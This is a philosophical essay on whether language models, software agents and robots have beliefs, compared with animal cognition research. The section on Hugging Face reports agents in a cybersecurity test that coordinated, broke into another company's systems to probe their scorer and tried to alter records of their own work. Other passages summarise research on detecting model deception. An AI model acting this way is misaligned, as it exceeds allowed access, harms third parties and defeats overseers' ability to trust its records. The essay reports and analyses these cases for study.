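Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some agents already have beliefs and desires, according to most leading theories. Their main examples are the agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a written backstory that gives its job, relationships and goals. It perceives the town through descriptions in English and acts by describing what it does.

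The harness records each observation as a sentence in a list called the memory stream. Because the list grows long, the language model (GPT-3.5-turbo) scores the memories for importance and selects those relevant to the current situation. It also draws general conclusions, for example about the agent's relationships, and writes a plan for each day, which it can revise if something unexpected happens. One agent's backstory gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the agent met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party, and worked their answers into its plans.

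They propose that such an agent believes something if its memory stream contains a sentence expressing that belief, and desires something if the stream contains a sentence beginning "You desire that". They then ask what each theory of belief and desire implies about these agents.

Stalnaker treats beliefs and desires as dispositions to act, and the party planner was disposed to do what would bring about a party if its beliefs were true. Ruth Barcan Marcus's version gives the same result, since she held that a person believes something if, given their needs and circumstances, they are disposed to act as if it were so. Interpretationists should agree, because without the goal of a party it is hard to see what connects the agent's many conversations that day.

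Many philosophers think dispositions are not enough for belief and hold that a belief is a representation inside the believer. Jerry Fodor set three conditions for such beliefs and desires. Beliefs must be capable of being true or false, and desires of being satisfied or unsatisfied; both must have effects; and the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the memory stream meets all three. Fodor also hypothesised that thinking takes place in an inner language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that for these agents the language is English.

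Researchers can easily test whether the sentences in an agent's file affect its behavior. If they change "The food is in the left box" to "The food is in the right box" and the agent then goes to the right box, the sentence was guiding it. Editing a network's activations to the same effect is much harder.

But a simple delivery robot could pass this test with a settings file containing the line "charger: left wall". The line can be true or false, and changing it changes where the robot goes. We don't credit the robot with a belief for this, because it does nothing else with the line, such as inferring that the right wall has no charger. So whether we credit an agent with a belief depends mostly on Fodor's third condition, which the agent meets only because of the language model that reads the file.

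The memory stream also fits some everyday generalisations about belief badly. Suppose it contains the sentence "The food is in the left box" and, later, "The person was holding the food all along." If every stored sentence were a belief, the agent would now have two conflicting beliefs, although it might act sensibly on the later one. And a sentence that the harness never retrieves has no effect. It seems better to say that the agent believes what the model would rely on when it reads the relevant entries. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could accept this change, but it makes the beliefs harder to identify from the file. It also brings back the question of whether the sentences mean anything to the system. Hattangadi and Schoubye would deny that they do.

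Another objection is that the model might be writing a story about someone who gives parties. The harness weakens this objection because in Smallville the invitations go out and the replies affect what the agent does next, whereas a character in a novel can plan a party without anyone receiving an invitation. Whatever the model is doing when it writes the plan, the plan controls behaviour as a person's plan would. Someone might still attribute the plan to the persona, but the larger system carries it out.

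Several theories give a less favourable answer. Eric Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience among the dispositions that make up a belief, so an agent that had the right behaviour and reasoning but no experience would be a borderline believer. On a hedonic theory of desire, wanting something partly consists in being disposed to feel pleasure at the thought that it is happening, so an agent that felt nothing would desire nothing. Psychofunctionalism defines belief by its role in a scientific theory of the human mind. Agents may not meet this definition because they work so differently inside, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that critics often object to the definition for excluding agents on that ground.

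Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that David Lewis's functionalism gives more support to the view that these agents have beliefs. Lewis starts from the platitudes of everyday psychology, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want, and identifies beliefs with whatever states make those platitudes true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that the sentences in these agents were designed to play the roles the platitudes describe. But a design can fail, and a programmer can call a file "beliefs" whatever the program does with it, so the platitudes have to be true of how the agent behaves.

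The support of four theories is less impressive than it first looks, because Stalnaker, Marcus, the interpretationists and Lewis all hold, roughly, that a system has beliefs if it is organised and behaves in the right way. Someone who rejects this assumption can reject all four verdicts. The argument also covers only agents built much like those in Smallville. Many newer agents keep their observations, reasoning and plans together in one long record, so they have no separate list of beliefs to examine.

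Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, object to treating agents built on language models as normal agents, meaning ones that sustain coherent goals, adapt across contexts and act with some degree of intention. They argue that these systems inherit the faults of the models inside them, such as making things up, and that external memory and tools don't fix these faults. This is a problem for the party planner, because any conversation it invents and records goes into the memory stream along with what it observed. But people also have false memories, and those are false beliefs. The faults would count against the agent having beliefs only if they were so common that attributing beliefs to it no longer predicted what it did.

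### Learning from what an action leads to

Calling a system an "agent" suggests that it has goals. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) offers a way to check whether it does, based on how the system learned. The paper compares two methods of training. In supervised learning, trainers give the system the correct output for each input, such as the word "dog" for a picture of a dog. In reinforcement learning, the system tries out actions and receives rewards, which may come many steps later.

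Both methods teach a system to respond selectively to its inputs, and Butlin says this is enough for agency by the criteria of the philosopher Fred Dretske. But he thinks that only reinforcement learning produces agents, because only it is sensitive to the instrumental value of an output, which is the value the output has because of what it leads to. A standard form of reinforcement learning adjusts the system to increase

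G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards after successive actions, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the left box has a latch and a robot has time for two actions. It gets a reward of 1 for taking the food out and nothing for opening the latch. It can instead pick up a crumb from the floor for a reward of 0.2, but then it won't have time to reach the food. With γ = 0.9, opening the latch and then taking the food is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is more than 0.2, so the robot learns to open the latch even though that earns nothing in itself. A robot that learned by supervision might open the latch too, but its training would have rewarded it for doing what the trainers had marked as correct, whether or not the food was then within reach.

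Pretraining a language model is like supervised learning in this respect. The model's guess about the next token has no effect on which token comes next, because the writer has already written it. If developers later train the model on whole tasks and reward it for the final result, that training favours actions for what they lead to. So two agents with identical harnesses could differ on Butlin's account if only one of the models had this further training. The Smallville agents are a doubtful case. They pursued goals over many steps, but nobody had trained GPT-3.5-turbo on the results of its actions in the town.

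Butlin has also argued that a system that uses a model of its environment to search ahead through possible actions can act for reasons, in one sense of the phrase. A robot would do this if it released a latch because it represented the box as open afterwards, but not if it released the latch out of trained habit. A state that represents where the food is has a clear role in such a search, the same role that an action criterion gives to beliefs.

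He accepts that many language agents are genuine agents, but treats desire as a further requirement. The Smallville files give a reason to do so. The sentence "You desire that there be a party" could work as an instruction, in which case the party planner might have a single standing disposition to do whatever its file told it to do, and no desire for a party as such. This would resemble Frankish's suggestion that a chat model wants only to play the chat game. We could still infer the agent's beliefs from its behaviour if we knew which instruction it was following.

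The philosopher Leonard Dung gives each system a profile of its agency instead of a yes-or-no answer. The profile records how goal-directed and autonomous the system is, how directly it can affect its surroundings, how well it plans far ahead, and whether it can act for reasons. A thermostat runs unattended and affects the room directly, but it can't plan. A chat model can write a detailed plan but depends on a user to carry it out. The agent that searched the folders scores higher than both on most counts, though a user still gave it its task. The ability to act for reasons matters most for belief, since someone who acts for a reason usually takes something to be true. The other parts of the profile affect how much evidence we get.

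### Whether an agent needs goals of its own

Tom Cochrane thinks the user's part in setting the task is decisive. In Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026), he starts from the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano's view that mental states are always about something. Cochrane adds that when we perceive or think, we are trying to pick out some aspect of the world. He concludes that a mental state is a task performed to achieve a goal, so whether agents have mental states depends on whether they have goals of their own. A book, for example, contains words that refer to things but doesn't have the goal of referring to them.

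He grants that agents come up with complex and unexpected sub-goals, but says these are meaningless apart from the larger aims that people set, just as running past a defender in football is meaningless unless the player is trying to score. Living things differ because they care about how things turn out, and their mental activity grows out of the processes that keep their bodies alive.

The weakest step in Cochrane's argument is from the claim that thinking is something we do to the claim that we do it for a goal. Someone who notices rain while waiting for a bus believes that it is raining, but need not have been trying to find out. Cochrane could reply that our senses are always working for us, but then the goal belongs to a process in the person, and it is less clear why a machine couldn't contain such a process.

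Acting on a goal that comes from someone else also doesn't seem to prevent a system from having beliefs. A guide dog stops at the kerb because it believes a car is coming, even though the walk to the shop was its handler's idea. Cochrane could reply that the dog also has goals of its own, such as food and company, while a language-model agent has nothing like them. But those goals don't explain why the dog stopped. If its belief can guide its actions toward the handler's goal, Cochrane would still need to explain why a believer must also have goals of its own.

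An action criterion requires a belief to guide what a system does in pursuit of goals, and in most versions it doesn't matter who set those goals. Cochrane's argument is a stronger reason to doubt that agents want anything for themselves, or that things can go well or badly for them, than to doubt that they have beliefs.

### What the agents at Hugging Face seem to have believed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) describes the argument that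 followed about whether people should talk of such systems as having intentions and desires.

To pass the test, an agent had to break into a practice target and hand in a piece of data as proof. A mistake in the test gave many of the agents targets that they couldn't break into in the intended way. Within hours, these agents had worked out how to get the correct data by another route. But they had read a paper about the test and took it to mean that the scorer would also check how they got the data, and would disqualify them. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked, and less an attempt to steal answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put such a check in place, so the agents could have handed in the data and passed.

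Much of the agents' behavior is puzzling unless we suppose that they wanted a passing score and falsely believed in the check. If they had only wanted to pass, we would expect them to hand in the data as soon as they had it, but they held it back. They also warned newcomers not to look at the data, because they thought that merely having seen it would count against them, and they looked for ways to alter the records of their own work. Supposing that they had both the desire and the belief also explains why they were so interested in the scorer.

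Attributing this belief to the agents also yields a testable prediction. If they had known that there was no check, they should have handed in the data, and they would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face. An agent that was simply inclined to break into things, or was acting out a story about hackers, would probably have attacked anyway. Researchers could rerun the test, tell some agents how the scoring really worked, and compare them with agents left to draw their own conclusions.

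METR could not run this comparison on the main model involved because OpenAI did not give METR access and said that OpenAI's own researchers could not use the model either. Another model might behave differently. The result could also be hard to interpret if an agent kept avoiding the check after being told the truth, because the agent might not have believed it.

METR describes a case in which belief may not be the right explanation. The agents took care over the record of their actions but made little effort to alter the record of their reasoning, which a scorer with full access could also have read. They may have believed that the scorer would not read it, but METR suggests that training may instead have left them with a tendency not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning. A belief should change in response to contrary evidence and affect other decisions that depend on it, while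 a tendency might do neither. Telling an agent that the scorer reads everything would help show which explanation is right.

The agents' goals are less clear than their belief about the scorer. METR found that they joined in partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers", and some took part in experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. That doesn't fit the assumption that each agent wanted only to pass. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's account, that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among the hardest 22%. This figure is weak evidence of how strongly any of them wanted to succeed, because agents with easier tasks could finish them and had less to discuss.

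Fortune describes the behaviour as a long and unrestrained form of reward hacking, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning finds a way to get the reward without doing what its developers wanted. This explanation is compatible with the one based on belief. Training may explain why the agents pursued a passing score so persistently, but we still need their mistake about the scorer to explain why they failed to hand in data that would have earned one.

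The evidence has limits. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, but the transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI systems, which they call often unreliable. What an agent writes as its reasoning may also differ from what drives its choices. In this case, though, the agents' actions fit the written reasons closely, and the agents used runs to study the scorer that they could have used for something else. The bets in Smolin and Wilder's experiment involved no such trade-off.

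### From camera images to movements

Robots act on the same kinds of things that dogs act on. A vision-language-action model controls a robot using images and instructions. One example is π0.5, which the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025. It receives pictures from the robot's cameras, the positions of its joints, and an instruction such as "clean the kitchen".

The model first writes a short phrase for the next step, such as "pick up the plate". It then uses the phrase and the camera pictures to work out a movement, starting from random numbers and adjusting them repeatedly until they form 50 sets of joint commands that make up a plausible movement. The robot makes this movement, which takes about a second. The cameras then take new pictures, and the cycle begins again.

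Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in homes absent from its training data, where robots it controlled tidied kitchens and bedrooms. The company had trained the model on about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes, along with data from other robots and captioned images from the web. The more homes the recordings covered, the better the model did in new ones. With recordings from about 100 homes, it did roughly as well as a version also trained on recordings from the test homes. When the company left out the web images, the model became much worse at picking out kinds of objects that were not in the robot recordings.

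The last result matters most here because it shows that what the model had learned from pictures and words helped guide its arm. The training of SayCan's language model never depended on whether the robot succeeded, whereas π0.5 is one network that learned language, images and movement together. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this kind of training could give internal states the function of representing the world.

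On Butlin's account, however, π0.5 may not be an agent. It learned mainly by imitating recorded movements, a form of supervised learning, so its training didn't depend on the results of its own movements. The company's next system, π*0.6, also learned from the results of the robot's own attempts, which more than doubled the rate at which it completed some of the hardest tasks. It is odd to conclude that only π*0.6 acts, when both systems would put the same plate in the same sink. Butlin's distinction seems more useful for deciding what a movement is for than for deciding whether a robot has beliefs.

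### The robot and the closed box

Suppose a robot like π0.5 stands in front of the two boxes with their lids open, and when someone asks it to fetch the food, it reaches into the left box. As with the dog, one reach is not enough evidence, and we would want to see it adjust in the same way when the situation changes. We should also put the food in the right box in half the trials, in case the robot reaches left only because the food was usually on the left in its training data. If it passed, it would have a state that carried information about the food, was caused by the food through a camera, and guided its arm.

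Now suppose the person puts the food into the left box while the robot watches, closes both lids, and then asks for it. The dog still walks to the left box. But π0.5 chooses its movements from the current pictures, which look the same whichever box the food is in. Its input contains no information about where the food went, so it can't have a belief about that, however skilfully it opens boxes. The text-only model is in a better position, because it has the typed account in its context.

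Adding a record would change this. A harness could have a language model describe what the cameras show, save the sentence "The person put the food in the left box," and then include it with the request. The robot would go to the left box because of what the cameras had shown earlier.

If the person had kept the food in one hand, the robot would open the left box and find it empty. If it then closed the lid and reported success, we would have reason to doubt that it had been looking for food. If it instead corrected its record and tried the right box, or asked the person to open their hand, it would have done everything that leads us to credit the dog with a false belief. It could also explain the mistake in words, which the dog can't do. Davidson might still ask how the robot had learned the word "food", but he could no longer object that it had never dealt with food.

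### Whose belief it would be

Once the robot has a camera, a language model, a file and an arm, it is unclear which of them has the belief. The language model makes the inferences, but it can't see or open the boxes on its own. The file contains the sentence but does nothing with it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the language model in an agent to a cerebral cortex, and we say that a person, not their cortex, believes the food is on the left.

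*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) uses "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of that process. If a belief is a state that guides such a process, it belongs to whatever has all the parts the process needs. For the robot, that is the whole system. Shanahan similarly denied that the bare model could have beliefs but allowed that some larger systems might.

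In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a related argument about an imaginary man, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. They argued that a museum's address in the notebook can be one of Otto's beliefs, because he uses it just as others use their memories. Many philosophers disagree and say Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook. This objection is harder to apply to the robot, because it has no other memory of what happened a minute ago to contrast with its file.

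Engineers can test which part of a system a belief depends on by swapping parts. Suppose they replace the language model and leave the file alone. If the robot still goes to the left box, its belief about the food depended on the file, and the new system has taken it over. If they erase the file and keep the model, that belief disappears, but the robot will still treat food as something that people eat. General beliefs like this depend on the model's weights, whatever system the model is part of.

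In the Hugging Face case, METR notes that a reset could return an agent to an earlier state of its memory but leave its messages in place. The agent could then learn from those messages what it had previously found out. Other agents could read them too, and one newcomer learned of the supposed check on the scorer from an agent that had arrived before it. Both then acted on the same false claim. It seems natural to say that each agent believed the claim, much as two people can believe the same rumour, because each read it, reasoned from it and acted on it.

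## Comparing the evidence about animals with the evidence about models

We can't ask a dog what it believes, so we infer from where it goes and what it wants that it believes the food is in the left box. A chat model will answer whenever we ask where the food is, but we have little evidence beyond its answers.

### Tolman's rats

An experiment with rats shows how the inference from action works. In 1946 the psychologist Edward Tolman and two colleagues trained 56 rats to cross a platform and follow a long raised runway, with several right-angled turns, to some food. They then blocked the runway and added 18 straight paths that fanned out from the platform. One path, path 6, led almost directly to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 (36%) ran to the end of path 6, and nine took the next most popular path.

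A rat that had only learned to repeat rewarded turns would have had no reason to choose path 6, because it had never run along that path. But path 6 was the obvious choice for a rat that wanted food and knew where the food had been. Tolman made the result famous in a 1948 paper, "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men". *Re-charting Tolman's cognitive maps* describes the usual account of that paper, which is that Tolman argued that rats must use real intentional states, representing the layout of familiar places, to find their way.

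The reasoning is sound, but most later experiments have not reproduced the result. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed 47 experiments with this kind of maze, including the original. The subjects, mostly rats, preferred the shortcut in only 17% of the experiments. In 32% they preferred a path right next to the blocked one, and in 26% they had no clear preference. Tolman had also put a lamp behind the food, so his rats might have been running towards the light, though rats in later experiments hardly ever did so. Duvelle and Grieves could not find a flaw that explains why Tolman's rats did so much better than the others. They conclude that this maze is a poor demonstration of mental maps, but that much other evidence still supports the idea.

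The failures are hard to interpret too, because the inference depends on what the rat wants. A new maze often makes rats anxious or curious, and they may take little interest in food. If a rat isn't looking for food, its choice of path doesn't tell us where it thinks the food is.

### Two unknowns

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describe this kind of reasoning as a triad of belief, desire and action. If we know two of the three, we can often make a good guess at the third. We can see what an animal does, and most of what it wants is likely to be feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating, so we can work out what it believes.

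There is no such list for language models. An obvious candidate is that a model wants to reduce its training loss, the measure of error that training pushes down. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda compare this to saying that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness. Natural selection works as if fitness were the goal, but animals don't think about fitness.

So with a chat model we know only what it writes. This is like knowing that two numbers add up to 10. If one of them is 3, the other must be 7, but if we know neither, we can't work out either of them. Suppose a user types that the food is in the left box, and the model later answers "The food is in the left box." Several combinations of desire and belief would produce this answer:

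| What the model wants | Where it takes the food to be |
|---|---|
| To inform the user | In the left box |
| To mislead the user | Somewhere else |
| To agree with the user | Anywhere |
| To play a character who thinks the food is on the left | Anywhere |

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda found a real case of this kind. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, adding that a correct answer would help the user make a biological weapon and that the model should reply with a single letter. Gemma chose a wrong letter, which could have been due to ignorance or an attempt to deceive the user. But it often went on to explain that it had answered this way to disrupt the user's plan, and revealing that would defeat the purpose of a lie. They think Gemma was probably trying to refuse while still following the instruction to give a letter.

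More observations normally help. If we also learn that the difference between the two numbers is 4, they must be 7 and 3. Similarly, we can watch the dog eat, then hide the food somewhere else and see where the dog goes next. But this works only if the unknowns stay the same between observations, and a model's beliefs may change.

### Beliefs that change with the prompt

In another experiment, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Google's Gemini model in a prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then called itself Qwen, and they found it very difficult to make it stop under normal circumstances. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The researchers think the plain statement changed what Gemini believed about itself.

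Other prompts seem to produce only acting. In one prompt from a test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini lied to the president, but it also described the agent's posture and tone of voice, as a novelist would. After prompts from this test, Gemini almost always identified itself as Gemini again when told that it could stop role-playing.

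If a model outputs in one conversation that the food is on the left and in another that it is on the right, we can't conclude that it lied in one of them. It may have been role-playing, or the second prompt may have changed what it believed. This variation seems less strange if we attribute beliefs to instances rather than to the model, since two instances can disagree just as two dogs can. But then what we learn about one instance may not apply to the next, whereas we can test the same dog on different days.

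We can often tell what people really believe when their actions contradict their words. We can't do this with a chat model, because it only produces words. The philosopher Jonathan Birch and his colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they adapted research on animal pain to language models. In one animal experiment, researchers gave hermit crabs electric shocks of different strengths to see how much pain would make them leave their shells. Birch told Scientific American that with AIs "there is no behavior, as such", because there is no animal to observe.

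That is true of a model that only chats, but an agent that searches folders or controls a robot behaves in ways we can observe. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda suggest that studying agents may be the solution, though they warn that realistic behaviour has more possible explanations.

### What researchers can do with a model but not with a rat

Animals can also leave us unsure whether an action comes from a belief or a habit. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden once its owner lets it out. The dog may want its owner to believe that it needs to go out, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. We can test this by watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably whining out of habit.

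Tests like this are slow, and each trial may change the animal. Researchers can test a rat's first response to Tolman's fan of paths only once. Tolman's rats came from strains that another researcher had bred for their performance in mazes, and none of the later studies used those strains. Rats also sometimes head towards their home cages, but Tolman didn't report where the cages were, and it is now too late to check.

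Researchers with access to a model can run the same weights on the same prompt a thousand times, then change one word and run them a thousand times more. Nothing carries over from one run to the next, so the model never gets used to the test. This is a great advantage over experiments on animals.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal states much more fully than an animal's. Duvelle and Grieves describe the one study that recorded brain cells during a version of Tolman's task. It followed cells that track which way a rat's head is pointing. The four rats took the shortcut in only one of 16 tests, yet the directions these cells signalled had shifted by less than one degree on average since training. So a lost sense of direction probably doesn't explain why the rats missed the shortcut. But the study covered only one type of cell, whereas researchers with access to a model can record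 every activation in the network.

Researchers can also edit a model more precisely than anyone can edit a dog's belief about a box. Asterisk describes an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit didn't change where the model placed the rest of Paris, and the model drew appropriate conclusions from it, such as recommending the tower to visitors to Italy.

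If researchers could give a model a belief and be sure the model held it, they would know two parts of the triad, the belief and the behaviour, and could use them to infer what the model wants. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda hoped to do this by training models on invented documents that describe a world in which some claim is true. But the method doesn't always work, especially when the claim is implausible. To check whether it has worked, researchers have to question the model and watch what it does, so they still have to infer its beliefs from its behaviour.

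Reading a model's internal states might also fail because there is nothing simple to find. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece clears the way for another to attack. An opponent can learn to expect this, even though no part of the program represents discovered attacks. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda don't think language models work just like this, but the example shows that a pattern can be useful for prediction even if it has no single internal cause.

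### Speech from a system that learned from speakers

In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, leaked conversations in which a language model called LaMDA wrote that being turned off would be like death and would scare it a lot. The same words from a person would be good evidence of fear, but Birch and the philosopher Kristin Andrews argue in an essay reproduced by YFile (2023) that they are not good evidence from LaMDA. LaMDA learned from a vast amount of human writing, which shows how people describe their feelings and which descriptions others find convincing. A model trained to write what a person would write will produce such descriptions whether or not it feels anything.

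Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem, though the model needn't intend to deceive anyone. They imagine a model that refuses to write an advertisement for a soldering iron because it would rather convince the user that it has feelings. Even this would prove little, they say, because their own essay would soon be in the training data. The problem also affects behaviour other than speech. A robot at Imperial College London, built to train doctors, makes pained faces when someone presses on it, but it only converts pressure into an expression copied from people.

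Octopuses and crabs, unlike language models, haven't learned from human writing which signs of pain people find convincing, so if a crab shows many different signs, the best explanation is that it feels pain. Animals that live with people can still mislead us. The horse Clever Hans seemed to do sums by tapping his hoof, but he was reading the faces and body language of the people who asked the questions. Asking the questions out of his sight would have exposed this, but we can't remove what a model has already learned from us.

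Andrews and Birch write about sentience, the capacity to feel, and their argument applies only partly to belief. It does make statements like "I'm certain the food is in the left box" weaker evidence, since the training data contain many people saying they are certain. It also makes a model's admission that it was wrong weaker evidence that the model understands what a mistake is.

But suppose a user describes a dozen moves in which the two boxes swap places, and the model correctly says where the food has ended up. It can't have copied the answer if nobody has described those moves before. If it succeeds with many new sequences, it must be tracking the food somehow, even if it learned to do so from human writing. A robot can imitate a pained face without feeling pain, but a model that reliably solves new problems like these is doing more than imitating someone who tracks the food. Whether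 such tracking is enough for belief depends on the criterion.

### A hypothesis about why talkers seem to have minds

Our own impressions may also be unreliable. In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) offers a hypothesis about why people attribute minds to chatbots even when they know how chatbots work. Throughout human evolution, anything that could hold a conversation was a living creature that had to keep itself alive. According to this hypothesis, our brains therefore came to treat fluent, responsive speech as a sign of such a creature. Language models now produce this kind of speech without being alive, and we respond as if someone were there. Telling people that nobody is there changes what they say about the system but has little effect on how they react to it.

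Macrine proposes testing this with two systems that run on the same model, one of which only writes while the other speaks aloud and presents itself as a person. Participants would first confirm they understood that neither system was conscious. If the hypothesis is right, they would give similar answers about whether each system has a mind, but they would confide more in the one that speaks and respond differently to its mistakes. If their reactions matched their stated beliefs, that would count against the hypothesis. Macrine cites an earlier experiment with 2,165 participants, in which adding a synthetic voice made people rate a model as more humanlike and its information as more accurate. This result fits the hypothesis but doesn't test its claim about evolution.

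If Macrine is right, we would have the impression of a mind whether or not a model had one, so the impression is weak evidence of a mind. That would be a problem for Cappelen and Dever, who rely on people being good at detecting minds, but it would not show that models lack beliefs. Macrine is mainly concerned with whether a system maintains itself as living things do, and a system might have beliefs without doing that. The hypothesis also covers only conversational models and leaves open the case of agents with memory and tools.

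### Expecting models to perform like people

We can also miss something a model can do because we are trying not to be fooled by it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two ways this happens. We may assume that a model failed a test because it lacks the ability, when something else about the test caused the failure. We may also dismiss an ability because the model doesn't do the task the way people do. For example, a model that has learned a general method of adding numbers can add, even if no human would use that method.

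Animal researchers have made the first mistake too. Asterisk describes how gibbons seemed unable to use tools because they ignored the ones researchers had left on the ground. But gibbons live in trees, and their hands are poorly suited to picking things up off a flat surface. When the researchers hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them readily.

Something similar can happen when researchers test whether a model understands that someone else is mistaken. Suppose Sam sees food go into the left box and leaves, and someone then moves it to the right box. A base model asked where Sam will look may ramble instead of answering in the required form. According to work by Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026), which van Duijn and colleagues cite, such a model may still show the ability in the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations of the text. It might assign a higher probability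 to "Sam looks in the left box" than to "Sam looks in the right box".

Comparisons with people can also be unfair when the people get more help. In a study that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had no preparation. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

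We sometimes judge other creatures by an exaggerated idea of what humans can do, which *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) calls "anthropofabulation", a term from Cameron Buckner. Studies of people in a virtual version of Tolman's maze show why this is a mistake. According to Duvelle and Grieves, many of them headed for the light even after the experimenters had moved it away from the reward. In one of the studies, the groups that rarely took the shortcut could point towards the reward just as well as the group that took it most. We would still say that these groups had some idea where the reward was, so we shouldn't require a model to act on everything it believes either.

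Still, some failures are evidence that an ability is missing. We accept that the gibbons failed because of their hands, since they succeeded once the tools were within easy reach. Anyone who blames a model's failure on the wording of a question should likewise be able to show that the model succeeds with better wording. If we accepted the excuse without that evidence, no result could count against the model.

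### Whether we have to treat the two cases alike

Someone who thinks the dog has a belief and the chat model doesn't can defend this view against the charge of bias towards animals, because they apply the same test to both. The dog passes because it wants food, and its walk to the left box makes sense if it believes the food is there. The chat model doesn't pass because it doesn't go anywhere and we don't know what it wants, so we can't reason about it in the same way. The model's fluency doesn't oblige them to credit it with beliefs, since their reason for crediting the dog with one never depended on speech.

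To be consistent, they have to credit anything else that passes the test with beliefs. If a robot does everything at the boxes that leads us to credit the dog with a belief, they can't deny that the robot has one because it is made of metal or works differently inside, since they would then be relying on something other than action.

They also have to ask for equally strong evidence in both cases. For decades, many psychologists were impressed that 36% of Tolman's rats took the shortcut, when about 8% would have done so by chance. GPT-3 named directions in text grids correctly less than half the time, but nearly three times as often as it would have by guessing. If we treat the first result as a sign of an ability and the second as a failure because it is far from perfect, we hold the model to a higher standard than the rats.

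Davidson denied that animals have beliefs on the grounds that they lack language, and other philosophers now deny that models have beliefs on the grounds that they lack senses, bodies or needs. Adult humans have all of these. A more general reply to the defence is that both denials may start from the human case and treat whatever the animal or model lacks as essential. Millière and Rathkopf say we can start with human abilities when deciding what to look for, but shouldn't assume that every mind must have them in the human form.

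Andrews and Birch describe a similar problem in research on consciousness. If we study only humans, we can't tell which features consciousness requires and which just happen to accompany it in us. They propose studying animals only distantly related to us, such as octopuses and bees, to see what all conscious creatures have in common.

If we accept that dogs and rats have beliefs, they are examples of belief without language. But animals give us no examples of belief without action, because every animal we credit with beliefs also acts. A text-only model might be the first example, but we can't use it as one until we have decided whether it has beliefs.

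The reply works best against someone who denies that the model has beliefs simply because it is so unlike us. It is less effective against Ramsey and Stalnaker, whose reason for connecting belief with action doesn't depend on humans, as Ramsey's chicken example shows. Even a criterion that started from the human case might still be correct. But anyone who says that the chat model can't believe the food is on the left because it has no legs should be able to explain why legs matter to belief. They might answer that legs let the dog go and check. That is a good reason, but it applies equally to a robot on wheels.

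## Choosing a verdict when the criteria disagree

Most systems meet some of the criteria for belief and not others. The table below applies the criteria to five cases. Language has two rows because using a language competently is much easier than having the history with things and speakers that Davidson required. The robot is like π0.5 but also keeps a written record of what its cameras have shown. The beliefs in question are about files for the software agent and about the boxes for the other cases. A case counts as meeting a criterion if it satisfies most versions of it.

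| Criterion | Dog | Text-only model | Multimodal model | Software agent | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language (competent use) | Unmet | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Language (Davidson's version) | Unmet | Unmet | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Grounding | Met | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Met |
| Action | Met | Disputed | Disputed | Met | Met |

The disputed entries have these explanations:

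- Davidson's version, multimodal model: it knows boxes only from text and from pictures that other people took.
- Davidson's version, software agent: it deals with files and can discuss them with a user, but it learned most of its words from text.
- Davidson's version, robot: it handles food and boxes, but it may have learned the words for them from text.
- Grounding, text-only model: its words may inherit their reference from the people who wrote its training data, but some philosophers require more direct contact.
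- Grounding, multimodal model: a photograph carries information about the scene, but the model doesn't always use it.
- Grounding, software agent: a file listing depends on what is in the folder, but training may not have given the model's states the function of tracking files.
- Action, text-only and multimodal models: a reply may be an action, but we don't know what the model wants to achieve by it.

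Some of the entries marked "met" are also disputed. Cochrane requires a system to have goals of its own, and so would change the last two entries in the action row to "unmet".

### Letting one criterion decide

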